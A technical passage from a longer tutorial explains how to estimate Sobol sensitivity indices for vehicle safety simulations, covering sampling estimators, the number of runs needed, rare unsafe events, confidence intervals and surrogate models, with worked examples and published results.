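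To build A and B, an engineer generates N points with 2d coordinates each, then puts the first d coordinates of each point in A and the rest in B. Kucherenko and Song (2016) note in *Different numerical estimators for main effect global sensitivity indices* that N should be a power of 2, such as 1,024, to keep the points evenly spread.

With random sampling, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many runs. For quasi-random points with d inputs, the theoretical rate is (ln N)^d/N, which is of little use at realistic sizes because it is about 5,200 for eight inputs and N = 1,024. Kucherenko and Song report that in practice the error falls at a rate between 1/√N and 1/N. For a linear function of four inputs, they found a rate close to 1/N. At that rate, cutting the error to a tenth takes only ten times as many runs.

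Latin hypercube sampling, a simpler alternative, cuts each input's range into N equally likely slices and takes one value from each. Zhang and Chen proved that it doesn't change the convergence rate of the pick-freeze formulas, though it brought modest improvements in their tests.

### Reusing one ordinary sample

Pick-freeze needs more runs as the number of inputs grows because each input requires its own set. With 99 inputs, 1,000 runs provide only ten rows for each first-order index. The method also needs specially paired runs, which an engineer can't extract from existing driving records.

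One way to avoid both problems is to sort ordinary runs by X_i and divide them into about √N equal bins. The average of Y in each bin approximates E[Y | X_i], and the variance of those averages approximates the numerator of the index. Sorting the same N runs by another input gives that input's index. Kucherenko and Song found that this method usually matched or beat the pick-freeze formulas. It is biased because the averages of small bins vary by chance, so with 1,024 runs in 32 bins, an input with no effect would get an index of about 0.03. The method has no version for total indices and is impractical for groups of more than two inputs.

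Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2022), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, a revised version of the 2020 paper, do without bins. They sort the runs by X_i and pair each one with the next. Neighbours have almost the same X_i but unrelated values of everything else, so they behave like a pick-freeze pair:

S_i = (avg(Y_j · Y_next(j)) − avg(Y)²) / V

The last run in the order is paired with the first. On the eight robot runs from A and B, the formula gives 0.36 for heading and 0.12 for distance. The estimate for heading is too low partly because the last pair joins the largest heading to the smallest, a mismatch that has little effect when there are hundreds of runs.

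They compared the method with pick-freeze on a product function of six inputs, repeating each analysis 500 times. For the strongest input, which has a true index of about 0.46, the typical errors were:

| Total runs | Pick-freeze | Rank-based |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 350 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 700 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

At 700 runs, pick-freeze had only 100 rows per matrix, and its error was about 0.10 for every input. The three weakest inputs have true indices of roughly 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04. The rank-based method's error for them was about 0.04, so neither method could rank them reliably.

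The rank-based formula gives no total indices, so it would miss a starting condition that acts only through interactions. Estimating an input's total index in a similar way would require runs with nearly equal values of all the other inputs, and such runs are rare when there are many inputs. The formula's proven convergence rate also requires the output to vary smoothly with X_i. That rate doesn't apply to an unsafe-event indicator, which jumps from 0 to 1, although the estimate still converges to the right value.

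### Nested simulation with bias correction

Nested simulation applies the definition directly but uses far fewer runs at each value. The engineer draws K values of X_i, makes n runs at each, and divides the variance of the K averages by the total output variance. The result is too high by (1 − S_i)/n, because an average of n runs still contains noise. For an index of 0.2 and n = 10, the estimate would be about 0.28.

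Zhang and Chen correct this bias with a jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with some of the runs left out. The bias is larger with fewer runs per value, so comparing the two estimates shows how much to subtract. This removes the bias, but cutting the error to a tenth still takes about 1,000 times as many runs, as it does without the correction. Their split jackknife, which estimates the overall mean from a separate preliminary sample, reduces that factor to 100, the same as for pick-freeze.

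In their tests, with 5,000 to a million runs, Janon–Monod was best for large indices and Owen's formula for small ones. The split jackknife was competitive at every size, so they suggest it when the size of the index is unknown. It shouldn't be combined with Latin hypercube sampling, though, because with a fixed n, a bias remains however large K is. The uncorrected nested estimator improves under Latin hypercube sampling and was the most reliable across index sizes.

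The runs built around heading don't give the index of starting distance, so Zhang and Chen divide the available runs among the inputs. The heading runs also don't give heading's total index, which requires another set of runs with all the other inputs held fixed.

### Updating the indices during the runs

*On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (Costa, Gadat and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates every index at once, including all interactions. It starts by giving each of the 2^d − 1 indices an equal share. At each step it picks a random group of inputs, runs one pick-freeze pair with that group held fixed, and raises or lowers the shares according to how much the pair's result differs from the current estimates. It then rescales the shares to add up to 1. The estimates can therefore never be negative, and the method doesn't need to store past runs.

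One test resembles a vehicle that switches modes, because the output follows one formula when the third input is negative and another when it is positive. Estimators that smooth over neighbouring runs from a single ordinary sample failed to find the correct indices, while the online method and ordinary pick-freeze both gave good results.

The number of indices still doubles with every added input. Costa and colleagues' longer test used 500 steps for each group of inputs. At that rate, eight starting variables would require 128,000 pairs of runs. The method can't use existing driving records because it needs pick-freeze pairs. Costa and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the true indices, but they don't yet have a central limit theorem, so the method can't provide the usual confidence intervals.

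## How many simulation runs are needed

An estimated Sobol index comes from a random sample of starting states, so repeating the analysis with a new sample gives a slightly different answer. The number of runs needed to make that difference small depends on the size of the index, how often the vehicle fails, and how the engineer will use the result.

### The error in one index

The pick-freeze numerator is an average of N independent products. The variance of such an average is the variance of one product divided by N, so the estimate has a standard error of σ/√N, where σ depends on the system and the index. For the Janon–Monod formula, Janon and colleagues give

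σ² = Var(Y·Y′ − (S/2)·(Y² + Y′²)) / Var(Y)²

Here S is the true index, and Y and Y′ are the mean-centered outputs of two runs that share only the value of X_i.

If X_i has no effect, S is 0 and the two outputs are independent. The variance of their product is then Var(Y)², which makes σ equal to 1. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so its half-width is roughly 2/√N:

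| Base sample size N | Half-width for an index near zero | Total runs with eight starting variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 10,000,000 |

Joshi and colleagues found that they needed about a million samples for GAS.

Large indices are easier to estimate. For a linear system with normal inputs, such as the crop-row robot rolling one metre without steering, the formula reduces to σ = 1 − S². With N = 10,000, heading's index is 0.84 ± 0.006 and distance's is 0.16 ± 0.019. The index of an input that acts only through interactions is harder to estimate. If Y = X1·X2 with standard normal inputs, the product of the paired outputs for X1 is X1²·X2·X2′. Its variance is the mean of X1⁴, which is 3, so the interval is √3 ≈ 1.7 times as wide as for an input with no effect.

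Small total indices have less sampling error than small first-order indices because Jansen's formula averages squared differences between paired runs. When an input has little effect, those differences are all small, and so is the error in their average. If the differences are normally distributed, a total index of 0.01 has a half-width of about 0.001 at N = 1,000. A first-order index of the same size has a half-width of 0.06.

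### Confidence intervals

Gamboa and colleagues proved a central limit theorem for pick-freeze estimates of Sobol indices. As N grows, the estimated indices approach a joint normal distribution centred on the true ones, with an error proportional to 1/√N. The theorem assumes independent inputs and a finite mean of Y⁴, which any bounded output has, including the unsafe-event indicator.

The joint distribution matters because estimates for different inputs share runs, so their errors are correlated. To find out whether speed matters more than heading, an engineer has to test the difference between the two indices. Gamboa and colleagues did this for a formula for an airliner's fuel load, to see whether a manufacturer should improve the engines or the aerodynamics. They could not reject the hypothesis that the engines' fuel consumption had the larger index, but this does not show that it did.

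The third input of the Ishigami function acts only through interactions, so its first-order index is zero. A test of whether an index is zero wrongly reported a first-order effect for this input about 5 per cent of the time, even with N as low as 10. In other examples, the test's power to detect real effects still rose with N.

A central limit theorem describes what happens as N grows without limit. Gamboa and colleagues proved two further results for finite samples:

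- A Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the gap between the true distribution of the error and the normal one. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N if the output has a finite sixth moment. They give an explicit constant only for a simplified estimator whose output has a known mean of zero.
- Concentration inequalities bound the chance that an estimate misses by more than a given amount, for any N, if the output stays within known limits.

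For small errors, the concentration inequality for the Janon–Monod formula gives roughly a normal tail with twice the standard error, so guaranteeing a given accuracy takes about four times as many runs as the normal approximation suggests. The inequality also contains the true variance and the true index. An engineer has to replace these with estimates, so the guarantee is no longer strict.

Most analysts use the bootstrap instead. It draws N of the existing rows at random, with replacement, and recomputes the index from them. After many repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. The runs in each row have to stay together, because the index is estimated by comparing runs that share inputs. In the earlier example with four rows, the first-order estimate for heading was 0.90. A resample with rows 1 and 2 twice each gives 0.72, and one with rows 3 and 4 twice each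 gives 0.97.

The bootstrap takes no extra runs, but it can't account for outcomes missing from the sample. Suppose again that a failure requires speed and heading to be in their top 10 per cent together, so that p is 0.01 and the first-order index of speed is 0.09. On average, both runs fail in only one of every 1,000 pairs that share a speed. A sample of 500 pairs has a 61 per cent chance of containing no such failures. If it contains none, the Janon–Monod estimate can't be positive in any resample, so the whole bootstrap interval lies at or below zero.

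Confidence intervals are also becoming available for the rank-based estimator, which works from one ordinary sample. *A Martingale Approach To Fluctuations of Rank Estimators in Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proves that the estimator's error is asymptotically normal and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs. The estimator needs a bias correction for its distribution to be centred on the true index.

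### Discarding inputs, ranking them and measuring their indices

An engineer may want to discard starting variables that don't matter, rank those that do, or know how large each index is. Sarrazin, Pianosi and Wagener (2016), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of environmental models*, test convergence separately for each of these goals. In three hydrological models, they found that the set of unimportant inputs and the ranking can both converge before the index values do. The number of runs needed varied so much between cases that they advise against any universal rule.

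One criterion for convergence of the index values is that every input's 95% bootstrap interval is at most 0.05 wide. If each row's contribution to the estimate has a standard deviation of 1, this takes about 6,100 rows. With eight starting variables, each row needs ten runs, for a total of about 61,000. An input that acts only through interactions may need three times as many.

The stability of a ranking can be measured by comparing pairs of bootstrap resamples and averaging the changes in rank, with each change weighted by the square of the larger of the input's two index estimates. Negligible inputs that swap places therefore hardly affect the result. The number of runs needed depends mainly on how close the important indices are. If two estimates have independent errors and a per-row standard deviation of σ = 1, separating indices that differ by 0.1 takes about 770 rows, and separating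 indices that differ by 0.01 takes about 77,000.

Many studies discard inputs whose index falls below a threshold of 0.01. Another option is to keep every input whose confidence interval lies above zero, but Sarrazin and colleagues consider this too cautious, since a negligible input can have a small positive index. With Jansen's formula for the total-order index, a thousand rows can be enough to apply the 0.01 threshold. A first-order index would need tens of thousands of rows for the same decision and could still miss an input that acts through interactions.

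Sarrazin and colleagues also collected results from earlier studies. Nossent and colleagues needed a base sample size of 12,000 for the index values to converge but fewer than 2,000 to rank the most important inputs. To obtain stable values, Tang and colleagues used a base sample size of 8,192 with 18 inputs (about 164,000 runs), and Yang used 3,000 with five inputs (about 21,000 runs). Janon and colleagues describe roughly 1,000 runs per input as typical for pick-freeze. That is usually enough to find the dominant inputs, but it leaves an uncertainty of about 0.06 in each small index.

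*Emulator-based global sensitivity analysis for flow-like landslide run-out models* (2020) increased N from 200 to 10,000 in steps of 200 for a model with three inputs. The estimates stabilised once N passed 4,000, and their intervals hardly narrowed once N passed 6,000, so the final analysis used 30,000 surrogate runs. Sampling error alone would have shrunk by 23 per cent as N rose from 6,000 to 10,000. Much of the remaining width therefore probably came from the surrogate, which more samples could not have corrected.

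Some analysts add samples until the indices stop changing. *Gaussian Processes enabled model calibration in the context of deep geological disposal* (2024) used this rule and stopped at 16,384 samples, when the largest changes were 0.0093 for first-order indices and 0.0071 for total indices. Sarrazin and colleagues object that estimates from two samples can agree by chance. This is more likely when the sample grows in small steps. Going from 1,000 to 1,100 rows typically changes an index near zero by 0.0095, although its standard error is still 0.03. Doubling the sample is a better check, because the typical change then equals the standard error at the larger sample size.

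When the ranking of inputs depends on the choice of index, more runs can't resolve the disagreement. *Sensitivity analysis for sets* (2023) compared four indices on maps of pollutant concentration, using about 1,000 model runs for each. One index ranked one input well above another, and a second index reversed the order. A single sample of 100 runs gave the same conclusions about screening and ranking, but these indices, some of them kernel-based, were designed for maps and are not ordinary Sobol indices.

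### Rare unsafe events

For an unsafe event, the pick-freeze numerator depends on how many pairs fail in both runs. The probability of this is

q = S_i·p(1 − p) + p²

which is close to p·S_i when p is small and much smaller than S_i. Among N pairs, the expected number of double failures is N·p·S_i. A count of rare events has a relative error of one over the square root of its expected value, so the relative error of the index is about

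1/√(N·p·S_i)

Estimating S_i to within 10 per cent therefore takes about 100 double failures. The speed and heading example, with p = 0.01 and S_i = 0.09, needs about 110,000 pairs to produce that many. With p = 0.001 and S_i = 0.05, 2 million pairs are needed. A full analysis of eight starting variables would then take 20 million runs, or 231 days at one second each. Estimating p to within 10 per cent would take only 100,000 runs.

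Most of the second runs are unnecessary, because if the first run of a pair is safe, the product of the two outputs is zero whatever the second run does. An engineer can therefore simulate the second run only if the first fails. In the speed and heading example, the 110,000 first runs yield about 1,100 failures, so each input needs about 1,100 second runs. With eight inputs, the first-order indices would take about 120,000 runs in total instead of a million.

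The engineer can estimate total indices from the same failures with fewer runs. Redrawing speed alone would prevent 90 per cent of these failures, and the engineer could estimate that share from 100 failed runs with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Finding 100 failures takes about 10,000 ordinary runs, and each input then needs another 100 runs in which only that input is redrawn.

Importance sampling draws dangerous starting states more often, so failures are easier to find, and gives each of those states a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose the engineer draws speed and heading independently, each from its top tenth half the time. A quarter of the runs then fail. Each failure has a weight of (0.1/0.5)², or 0.04, so the estimate of p is still 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. Collecting 1,100 failures now takes 4,400 runs instead of 110,000.

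This example assumes that the engineer already knows where the failures are. A sampling distribution that favours the wrong region can miss part of the unsafe set, and the confidence interval may not show this. Methods such as subset simulation and improved cross-entropy therefore work in stages, using the results of each stage to choose where to sample next.

In the test by Ehre and colleagues with three correlated inputs, 40,000 runs steered by improved cross-entropy gave more accurate first-order indices than millions of pick-freeze runs. The gain in accuracy came from reusing failures, since densities fitted to the roughly 5,300 failures among 1 million ordinary runs gave equally accurate indices. Steering reduced the number of runs from 1 million to 40,000, a factor of 25.

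### Signs of too few runs

Sobol indices cannot be negative, so a negative estimate must contain sampling error. In *Learning to Choose*, Loachamin-Suntaxi, Lazar and colleagues (2026) built a system of language-model agents that select and run sensitivity analyses, and tested it on a product of 15 factors, a standard benchmark with known indices. With N = 25,000, the first-order and total estimates for the eight weakest inputs were negative in all three sessions.

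The true first-order indices of those eight inputs range from about 0.00004 to 0.005. If 25,000 is the base sample size, the half-width is 0.012. If it is the total number of runs, each matrix has about 1,470 rows and the half-width is 0.05. Either way, the sampling error is larger than the indices. Reducing the half-width to 0.005 would take about 150,000 rows, or 2.6 million runs for a full analysis.

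Eight negative values at once do not necessarily indicate a systematic fault, because errors in the estimates for weak inputs tend to move together. Replacing one weak input in matrix A hardly changes the outputs, so all eight estimates can use almost the same numbers. Jansen's formula cannot produce negative total indices, so using it would have avoided them without any more runs.

The estimates were still good enough for discarding inputs, since the different methods the system tried agreed that the first six inputs dominated and the other nine were negligible. But the system's minimum of 500(d + 2) runs for d inputs is far too low for measuring small indices, because it gives only 500 rows per matrix and a half-width of about 0.09.

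If the inputs are independent, first-order indices that add up to more than 1 are another sign of sampling error. In a test on a loaded beam with four inputs, Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues obtained a sum of 1.044 with N = 8,500. Their system recommended doubling N, which reduces the error by only 29 per cent. A first-order estimate above the same input's total index also indicates sampling error. Total indices can add up to more than 1 without sampling error, although the system repeatedly reported such a sum as surprising.

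Clipping estimates that fall outside the possible range of 0 to 1 hides estimation error. Ehre and colleagues clipped all estimates to this range before comparing methods. For the function with three inputs, this changed only the results of the two pick-freeze estimators, even though they used millions of runs. An analyst who clips estimates should also report the original values, because a row of zeros looks much more certain than values such as −0.03 and 0.02.

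### Thousands of inputs

Small errors in the estimated indices add up when there are many inputs. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Portone, Debusschere and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 samples. Ten inputs have first-order indices between roughly 0.1 and 0.001, and the other 990 have indices of about 0.0001. Statistical noise makes the estimates sum to far more than 1, which is impossible for the true indices. An average overestimate of 0.001 per input adds 1 to the sum.

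The binning method described earlier uses ordinary runs and discards any index too small to distinguish from zero at the given sample size. A filter like this is necessary even in a small analysis. If an engineer tests 15 irrelevant inputs separately at the 5 per cent level, and the errors are independent, there is a 54 per cent chance that at least one will appear to matter.

An analysis can have thousands of inputs if it treats every random number in the perception noise as a separate input, though vehicles rarely have that many starting variables. Usually only a few of these inputs matter. *Randomized pick-freeze for sparse Sobol indices estimation in high dimension* (de Castro and Janon, 2018) uses this to avoid estimating each index separately. The method freezes a random group of inputs, often about half of them, and estimates the group's index. If the inputs don't interact, the group's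 index is the sum of its members' indices. Repeating this with different groups gives a set of equations, and a regression method called the lasso looks for a solution in which most indices are zero.

In a test with 300 inputs, three of which mattered, 30 random groups were enough to find all three and rank them correctly. This took 180,000 runs, compared with 903,000 for ordinary pick-freeze with the same base sample size.

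De Castro and Janon also calculated, without running a simulation, how many runs a model with 30,000 inputs would need if only three of them mattered. With 100 groups and a base sample size of 1 million, their method would need 300 million runs to identify, with 95 per cent confidence, every input with an index above 0.03. Estimating the indices one at a time would take 6.1 billion runs by their calculation.

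That twentyfold saving is overstated. The 300 million runs allow an error of 0.03 either way, while the 6.1 billion allow only 0.015 either way, for a total interval width of 0.03. The larger figure also counts two new runs for every pair, although the first run in each pair can be reused for every input. After correcting for both differences, estimating the indices one at a time takes about 760 million runs, or 2.5 times as many as the randomized method.

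The assumption that inputs don't interact is a more serious limitation for vehicle safety. In the speed and heading example, freezing both inputs gives a group index of 1, but their first-order indices add up to only 0.18. The equations would be wrong in this case, and running more simulations would not fix the error.

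## Surrogate models that replace the simulator

A full analysis of eight starting variables with a base sample size of 10,000 takes 100,000 simulator runs. At one minute per run, that is 69 days on a single computer, whereas 500 runs take just over eight hours. A surrogate model is a fast approximation of the simulator, fitted to a limited number of runs, such as these 500. The engineer then computes the indices on the surrogate, where a million evaluations take very little time.

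The error in the resulting index has two parts:

estimated index − true index = (estimated index − surrogate's exact index) + (surrogate's exact index − true index)

More surrogate evaluations reduce the first bracket, the sampling error, but not the second, the surrogate error. Reducing the surrogate error takes more simulator runs, better-chosen initial conditions for those runs, or a different kind of surrogate. An analyst who reports only the sampling error may therefore have a precise estimate of the surrogate's index that is far from the simulator's.

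### Polynomial chaos

A polynomial chaos expansion approximates the output by a weighted sum of polynomials in the inputs:

f(X) ≈ sum over α of c_α · Ψ_α(X)

Each Ψ_α is a product of polynomials, each in a single input, and α lists their degrees. For example, α = (2, 0, 1) gives a second-degree polynomial in X1 times a first-degree polynomial in X3. Joshi and colleagues use this kind of expansion in GAS, their surrogate of a whole vehicle.

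The polynomials have to match the input distribution so that they are orthonormal, which means that the product of two different terms has a mean of 0 and the square of each term has a mean of 1. The first few are:

| Input distribution | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal (Hermite polynomials) | 1 | x | (x² − 1)/√2 |
| Uniform from −1 to 1 (Legendre polynomials) | 1 | √3·x | √5·(3x² − 1)/2 |

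When we square the expansion and average it, all the cross terms vanish, just as they do in Sobol's own decomposition. The constant coefficient is therefore the mean of the output, and the squares of the other coefficients add up to its variance. The indices follow directly:

S_i = (sum of c_α² over terms that contain only X_i) / (sum of c_α² over all terms except the constant)

ST_i = (sum of c_α² over all terms that contain X_i) / (sum of c_α² over all terms except the constant)

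Computing these indices requires no pick-freeze sampling, so they have no error from it. The formulas require independent inputs, because otherwise the products of single-input polynomials aren't orthonormal.

The crop-row robot that rolls 0.44 m without steering makes a complete example. Its starting distance and its heading each shift the final position by a standard deviation of 7.6 cm. In units of 7.6 cm, the squared final distance is Y = (X1 + X2)², where X1 and X2 are standard normal. Written in Hermite polynomials, this is

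Y = 2 + √2·[(X1² − 1)/√2] + √2·[(X2² − 1)/√2] + 2·[X1·X2]

The squared coefficients, excluding the constant's, are 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 8. The first-order indices are 2/8 = 1/4 each, the interaction index is 4/8 = 1/2 and each total index is 3/4, as before.

An engineer with only a simulator has to find the coefficients from runs. Because the terms are orthonormal, each coefficient is the mean of f(X)·Ψ_α(X). Quadrature replaces this mean with a weighted sum over a few chosen starting states. For a standard normal input, the values −√3, 0 and √3 with weights 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 are enough here. For the robot, they correspond to starting distances of −13.2, 0 and 13.2 cm and headings of −17.3, 0 and 17.3 degrees. The nine runs give these values of Y:

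| | Heading −√3 | Heading 0 | Heading √3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance −√3 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Distance 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Distance √3 | 0 | 3 | 12 |

To get the coefficient of X1·X2, we multiply each output by X1·X2 and by its two weights, then add the results. Only the two corners with an output of 12 contribute. Each gives 12 × 3 × 1/36 = 1, so the coefficient is 2, which is correct.

The same grid with eight inputs would take 3⁸ = 6,561 runs. Regression can use runs from any starting states. It picks the coefficients that minimise the squared differences between the expansion and the outputs. If the output is a noise-free second-degree polynomial in two inputs, six well-placed runs recover it exactly. Another option is to average the product of output and polynomial over random runs, but this leaves sampling error even when the polynomial form is right. Panin (2019) compared the two methods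 in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*. Regression improved much faster as noise-free runs were added, while averaging was more stable when there were barely more runs than terms.

### The number of terms

An expansion of degree k in d inputs has (d + k)!/(d!·k!) terms, or "d + k choose k":

| Inputs | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 5 | Degree 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
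| 2 | 6 | 10 | 21 | 36 |
| 8 | 45 | 165 | 1,287 | 6,435 |
| 15 | 136 | 816 | 15,504 | 170,544 |

Ordinary regression needs at least as many data points as terms, and usually several times as many. Corona Guevara and Hu (2026) ran into this limit in *Structured Neural Chaos* with a loaded beam whose random stiffness they described with seven inputs. They treated position along the beam as an eighth input and fitted expansions to 4,096 simulated beams. The indices improved as the expansion's degree rose to 7, but higher degrees gave unstable results.

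One way to reduce the number of terms is to drop products of high powers while keeping high powers of single inputs. Panin used a rule of this kind to cut polynomials of up to degree 20 in two inputs from 231 terms to 91. Another is to leave out all interactions among three or more inputs. Sparse or regularised regression instead uses the data to determine which terms matter, by penalising large coefficients or setting most of them to zero.

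In *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates*, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Ubaru and colleagues (2025) used regularised regression to fit a polynomial surrogate with 56 terms to only 50 data points. Each point was a neural network trained to choose the conditions of a chemical reaction, and the five inputs described differences in the data used in its training. The surrogate's 95 per cent intervals contained 97 to 100 per cent of new results for three of the four choices the network makes, but only 77 per cent for the choice of additive, which varied most between networks.

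Dropping terms also distorts the indices of the terms that remain. When Corona Guevara and Hu pruned too many terms from their surrogate of the beam, it underestimated the total variance. Dividing by this smaller variance made the first-order index of the leading input too high. Several total indices were too low because pruning had removed interactions.

A surrogate that includes only interactions between pairs of inputs can miss most of the variance in vehicle failures. If failure requires three independent inputs to all be in their top 10 per cent, the three-way interaction alone accounts for 73 per cent of the variance of the unsafe event.

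### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process treats the simulator's output as a random function whose values at nearby starting states are correlated. After fitting, it gives a prediction and a variance for every new state. Suppose the simulator has one input, its output has prior mean 0 and variance 1 everywhere, and a single run gives output y. A common choice of correlation is exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between two points in units of a fitted length scale. At r = 1 from the run, the correlation is 0.61, so the prediction is 0.61·y with a variance of 1 − 0.61² = 0.63. The variance is zero at the run itself, and far from the run the prediction approaches 0 and the variance approaches 1.

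With n runs, the same calculation uses matrices:

prediction = k(x)ᵀ·K⁻¹·y

variance = 1 − k(x)ᵀ·K⁻¹·k(x)

K contains the correlations between the runs, k(x) contains the correlations between the new state and each run, and y contains the outputs. Each input usually has its own length scale. The time needed to invert K grows with the cube of the number of runs, so the basic method becomes slow beyond a few thousand runs.

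The simplest way to get indices is to apply pick-freeze to the predictions, but this ignores the variance. Kapusuzoglu and Mahadevan (2021), in *Information fusion and machine learning for sensitivity analysis using physics knowledge*, describe a procedure that includes it:

1. Draw the pairs of starting states that pick-freeze needs.
2. Draw one random function from the fitted Gaussian process and read off its values at all those states.
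3. Compute the index from these values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random functions.

The spread of the results measures the uncertainty from having few simulator runs. The values in step 2 have to come from one function, because drawing each value separately would add independent noise to the outputs, which would raise their variance and lower every first-order index.

Kapusuzoglu and Mahadevan point out that this spread doesn't include bias, which an engineer can only detect by comparing predictions with further simulator runs. Bias is likely when a vehicle changes mode suddenly, because the correlation function above assumes a very smooth output. The result can then be a narrow interval around a wrong index.

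### Neural networks

A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match those of the simulator runs. An ordinary network has no coefficients that give the Sobol indices directly, so the engineer applies pick-freeze to the network to estimate them.

Kapusuzoglu and Mahadevan estimate the uncertainty in the indices using Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's neurons for each prediction. Repeating this gives a range of predictions and hence a range of indices. In two applications, 3D printing and lake temperatures, networks gave narrower ranges than Gaussian processes, though this doesn't mean the networks were more accurate. The uncertainty estimates depend on the analyst's choices of network layout, training length and share of neurons to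 switch off.

A surrogate can combine simulation with experiments. In one example, a surrogate was trained on 1,310 simulated cases and then updated with 39 real experiments. Predictions that broke known physical laws were also penalised. A vehicle team with thousands of simulated runs and a few dozen field trials could do the same, for example by penalising predicted stopping distances shorter than the tyres' grip allows.

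Hanna, Varsos and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative analysis of metamodels for lumped cardiovascular models*, compared all three types of surrogate on models of blood circulation and found neural networks the most convenient. But those models run quickly, so training data were easy to generate. Neural networks may not be the most convenient choice for a driving simulator that can supply only a few hundred runs.

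Structured neural chaos, by Corona Guevara and Hu, uses neural networks but keeps the convenient formulas of polynomial chaos. It represents an output that varies over time or space as a sum of terms, each a function of time or position multiplied by a function of one or two inputs. The method adds the term that best fits the remaining error, one at a time, and keeps it only if it reduces that error enough. It makes the functions of the inputs orthonormal, so the Sobol indices at any moment follow from the squares of the functions of time or position. Neural networks then learn both sets of functions.

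They tested it on five differential equations with 2 to 13 random inputs, using direct simulation as the reference:

| Problem | Inputs | Runs for fitting | Terms kept | Error in first-order indices | Training time | Direct simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple nonlinear equation | 2 | 512 | 5 | 0.2% | 1 min | 1.6 min |
| Loaded beam | 7 | 4,096 | 24 | 0.08% | 9 min | 25 min |
| Heat conduction | 13 | 8,192 | 94 | 1.1% | 51 min | 5 days |
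| Transport by a flow | 6 | 4,096 | 12 | 0.1% | 2.9 hours | 14 hours |
| Burgers' equation (steep fronts) | 6 | 8,192 | 22 | 0.6% | 2.9 hours | 14 hours |

The direct calculations used 131,072 samples for heat conduction and 262,144 for each of the others, so a surrogate would save less computation for an analyst who needs less accuracy. On the beam, the degree-7 polynomial expansion gave a good mean and variance but noticeably worse indices, especially near the ends, where the beam hardly moves. However, Corona Guevara and Hu didn't test a separate expansion at each of the 51 positions. With seven inputs, a degree-5 expansion has 792 terms, so 4,096 runs could be enough to fit it, and all 51 fits could share most of the computation.

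Vehicles would be a harder test for this method because, before training the networks, it restricts each function of the inputs to a polynomial of degree 3 at most. Its flexibility is mainly in time and space, so it has no special ability to follow a sudden change in the output between nearby starting states. It also includes interactions between at most two inputs, although Corona Guevara and Hu say it could include higher-order ones.

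### How surrogate error limits the error in an index

Panin found a simple link between the accuracy of a surrogate and the accuracy of its indices. Let E be the surrogate's root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the output. Then, for every first-order, total or group index,

|surrogate index − true index| ≤ E

A second bound is tighter for small indices:

|surrogate index − true index| ≤ E·(E + 2√S)

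Here S is the true index. If S is zero, the error is at most E². A corresponding formula covers indices close to 1.

| Share of variance the surrogate explains | E | Largest error in any index | Largest error if S = 0.05 | Largest error if S = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.01 |
| 99.9% | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.001 |

A surrogate that explains 90 per cent of the variance guarantees very little about the ranking of the indices. Even at 99 per cent, two estimated indices have to differ by more than 0.2 before their order is certain.

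The first bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because Panin gives a case that reaches it. The true function is 0.5 times a term in X1 plus 0.87 times a term in X2, so the indices are 1/4 and 3/4. The surrogate has coefficients of 0.75 and 0.43. It explains 75 per cent of the variance, which makes E equal to 0.5, but its indices are 3/4 and 1/4, the reverse of the true values.

Both bounds apply to any type of surrogate and any choice of fitting runs. They assume independent inputs, a finite output variance and surrogate indices with negligible sampling error. The engineer also needs to know E, which Panin estimates from runs held out of the fit, about 15 per cent of the total. Panin then uses the estimated index in place of S. The test runs must come from the input distribution that the indices describe. With very few test runs, the estimate of E is unreliable.

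A common alternative is to bootstrap the surrogate by refitting it to random resamples of the runs. Panin found that the resulting intervals can be too wide with few runs and too narrow with many. As the number of runs grows, the refitted surrogates all converge on the same approximation, so the interval shrinks even if that approximation is wrong.

Perception noise complicates the check. A surrogate fitted to noisy runs approximates the expected outcome for each starting state, so its indices describe the noise-averaged output. If noise has a total index of 0.3, even a perfect surrogate explains only 70 per cent of the variance in single test runs. The engineer has to subtract the noise variance or average repeated test runs before estimating E.

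Panin's results on the speed of convergence need stronger assumptions, namely randomly drawn starting states and an output with roughly p continuous derivatives. For noise-free outputs and regression on Legendre polynomials, the mean squared error of an index falls at least as fast as

(n / ln n)^(−p/d)

where n is the number of runs. For pick-freeze, it falls in proportion to 1/n. Leaving the logarithm aside, the surrogate has a guaranteed advantage only if p is greater than d, so eight starting variables would require more than eight derivatives. With noisy outputs, the guaranteed rate is always slower than 1/n. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual fits are often much better. For a standard function with three inputs and 125 terms, the guarantee only begins at 2.1 million runs.

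Errors in practice can also be well below the first bound. Mäkelburg, Schwabe and Acosta (2026), in *Estimating Inconsistency Response Surfaces under Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical System Development*, compared surrogate and direct indices for systems such as cars, satellites and medical devices. The output was the probability that two engineering models of the same system contradict each other, and the three inputs were the size, position and correlation of the uncertainty in those models, rather than initial states. Their neural network explained 98.3 per cent of the variance on 13 scenarios not used in training, so the bound allows errors of up to 0.13. The first-order indices differed from the direct ones by at most 0.02, and the total indices by at most 0.05.

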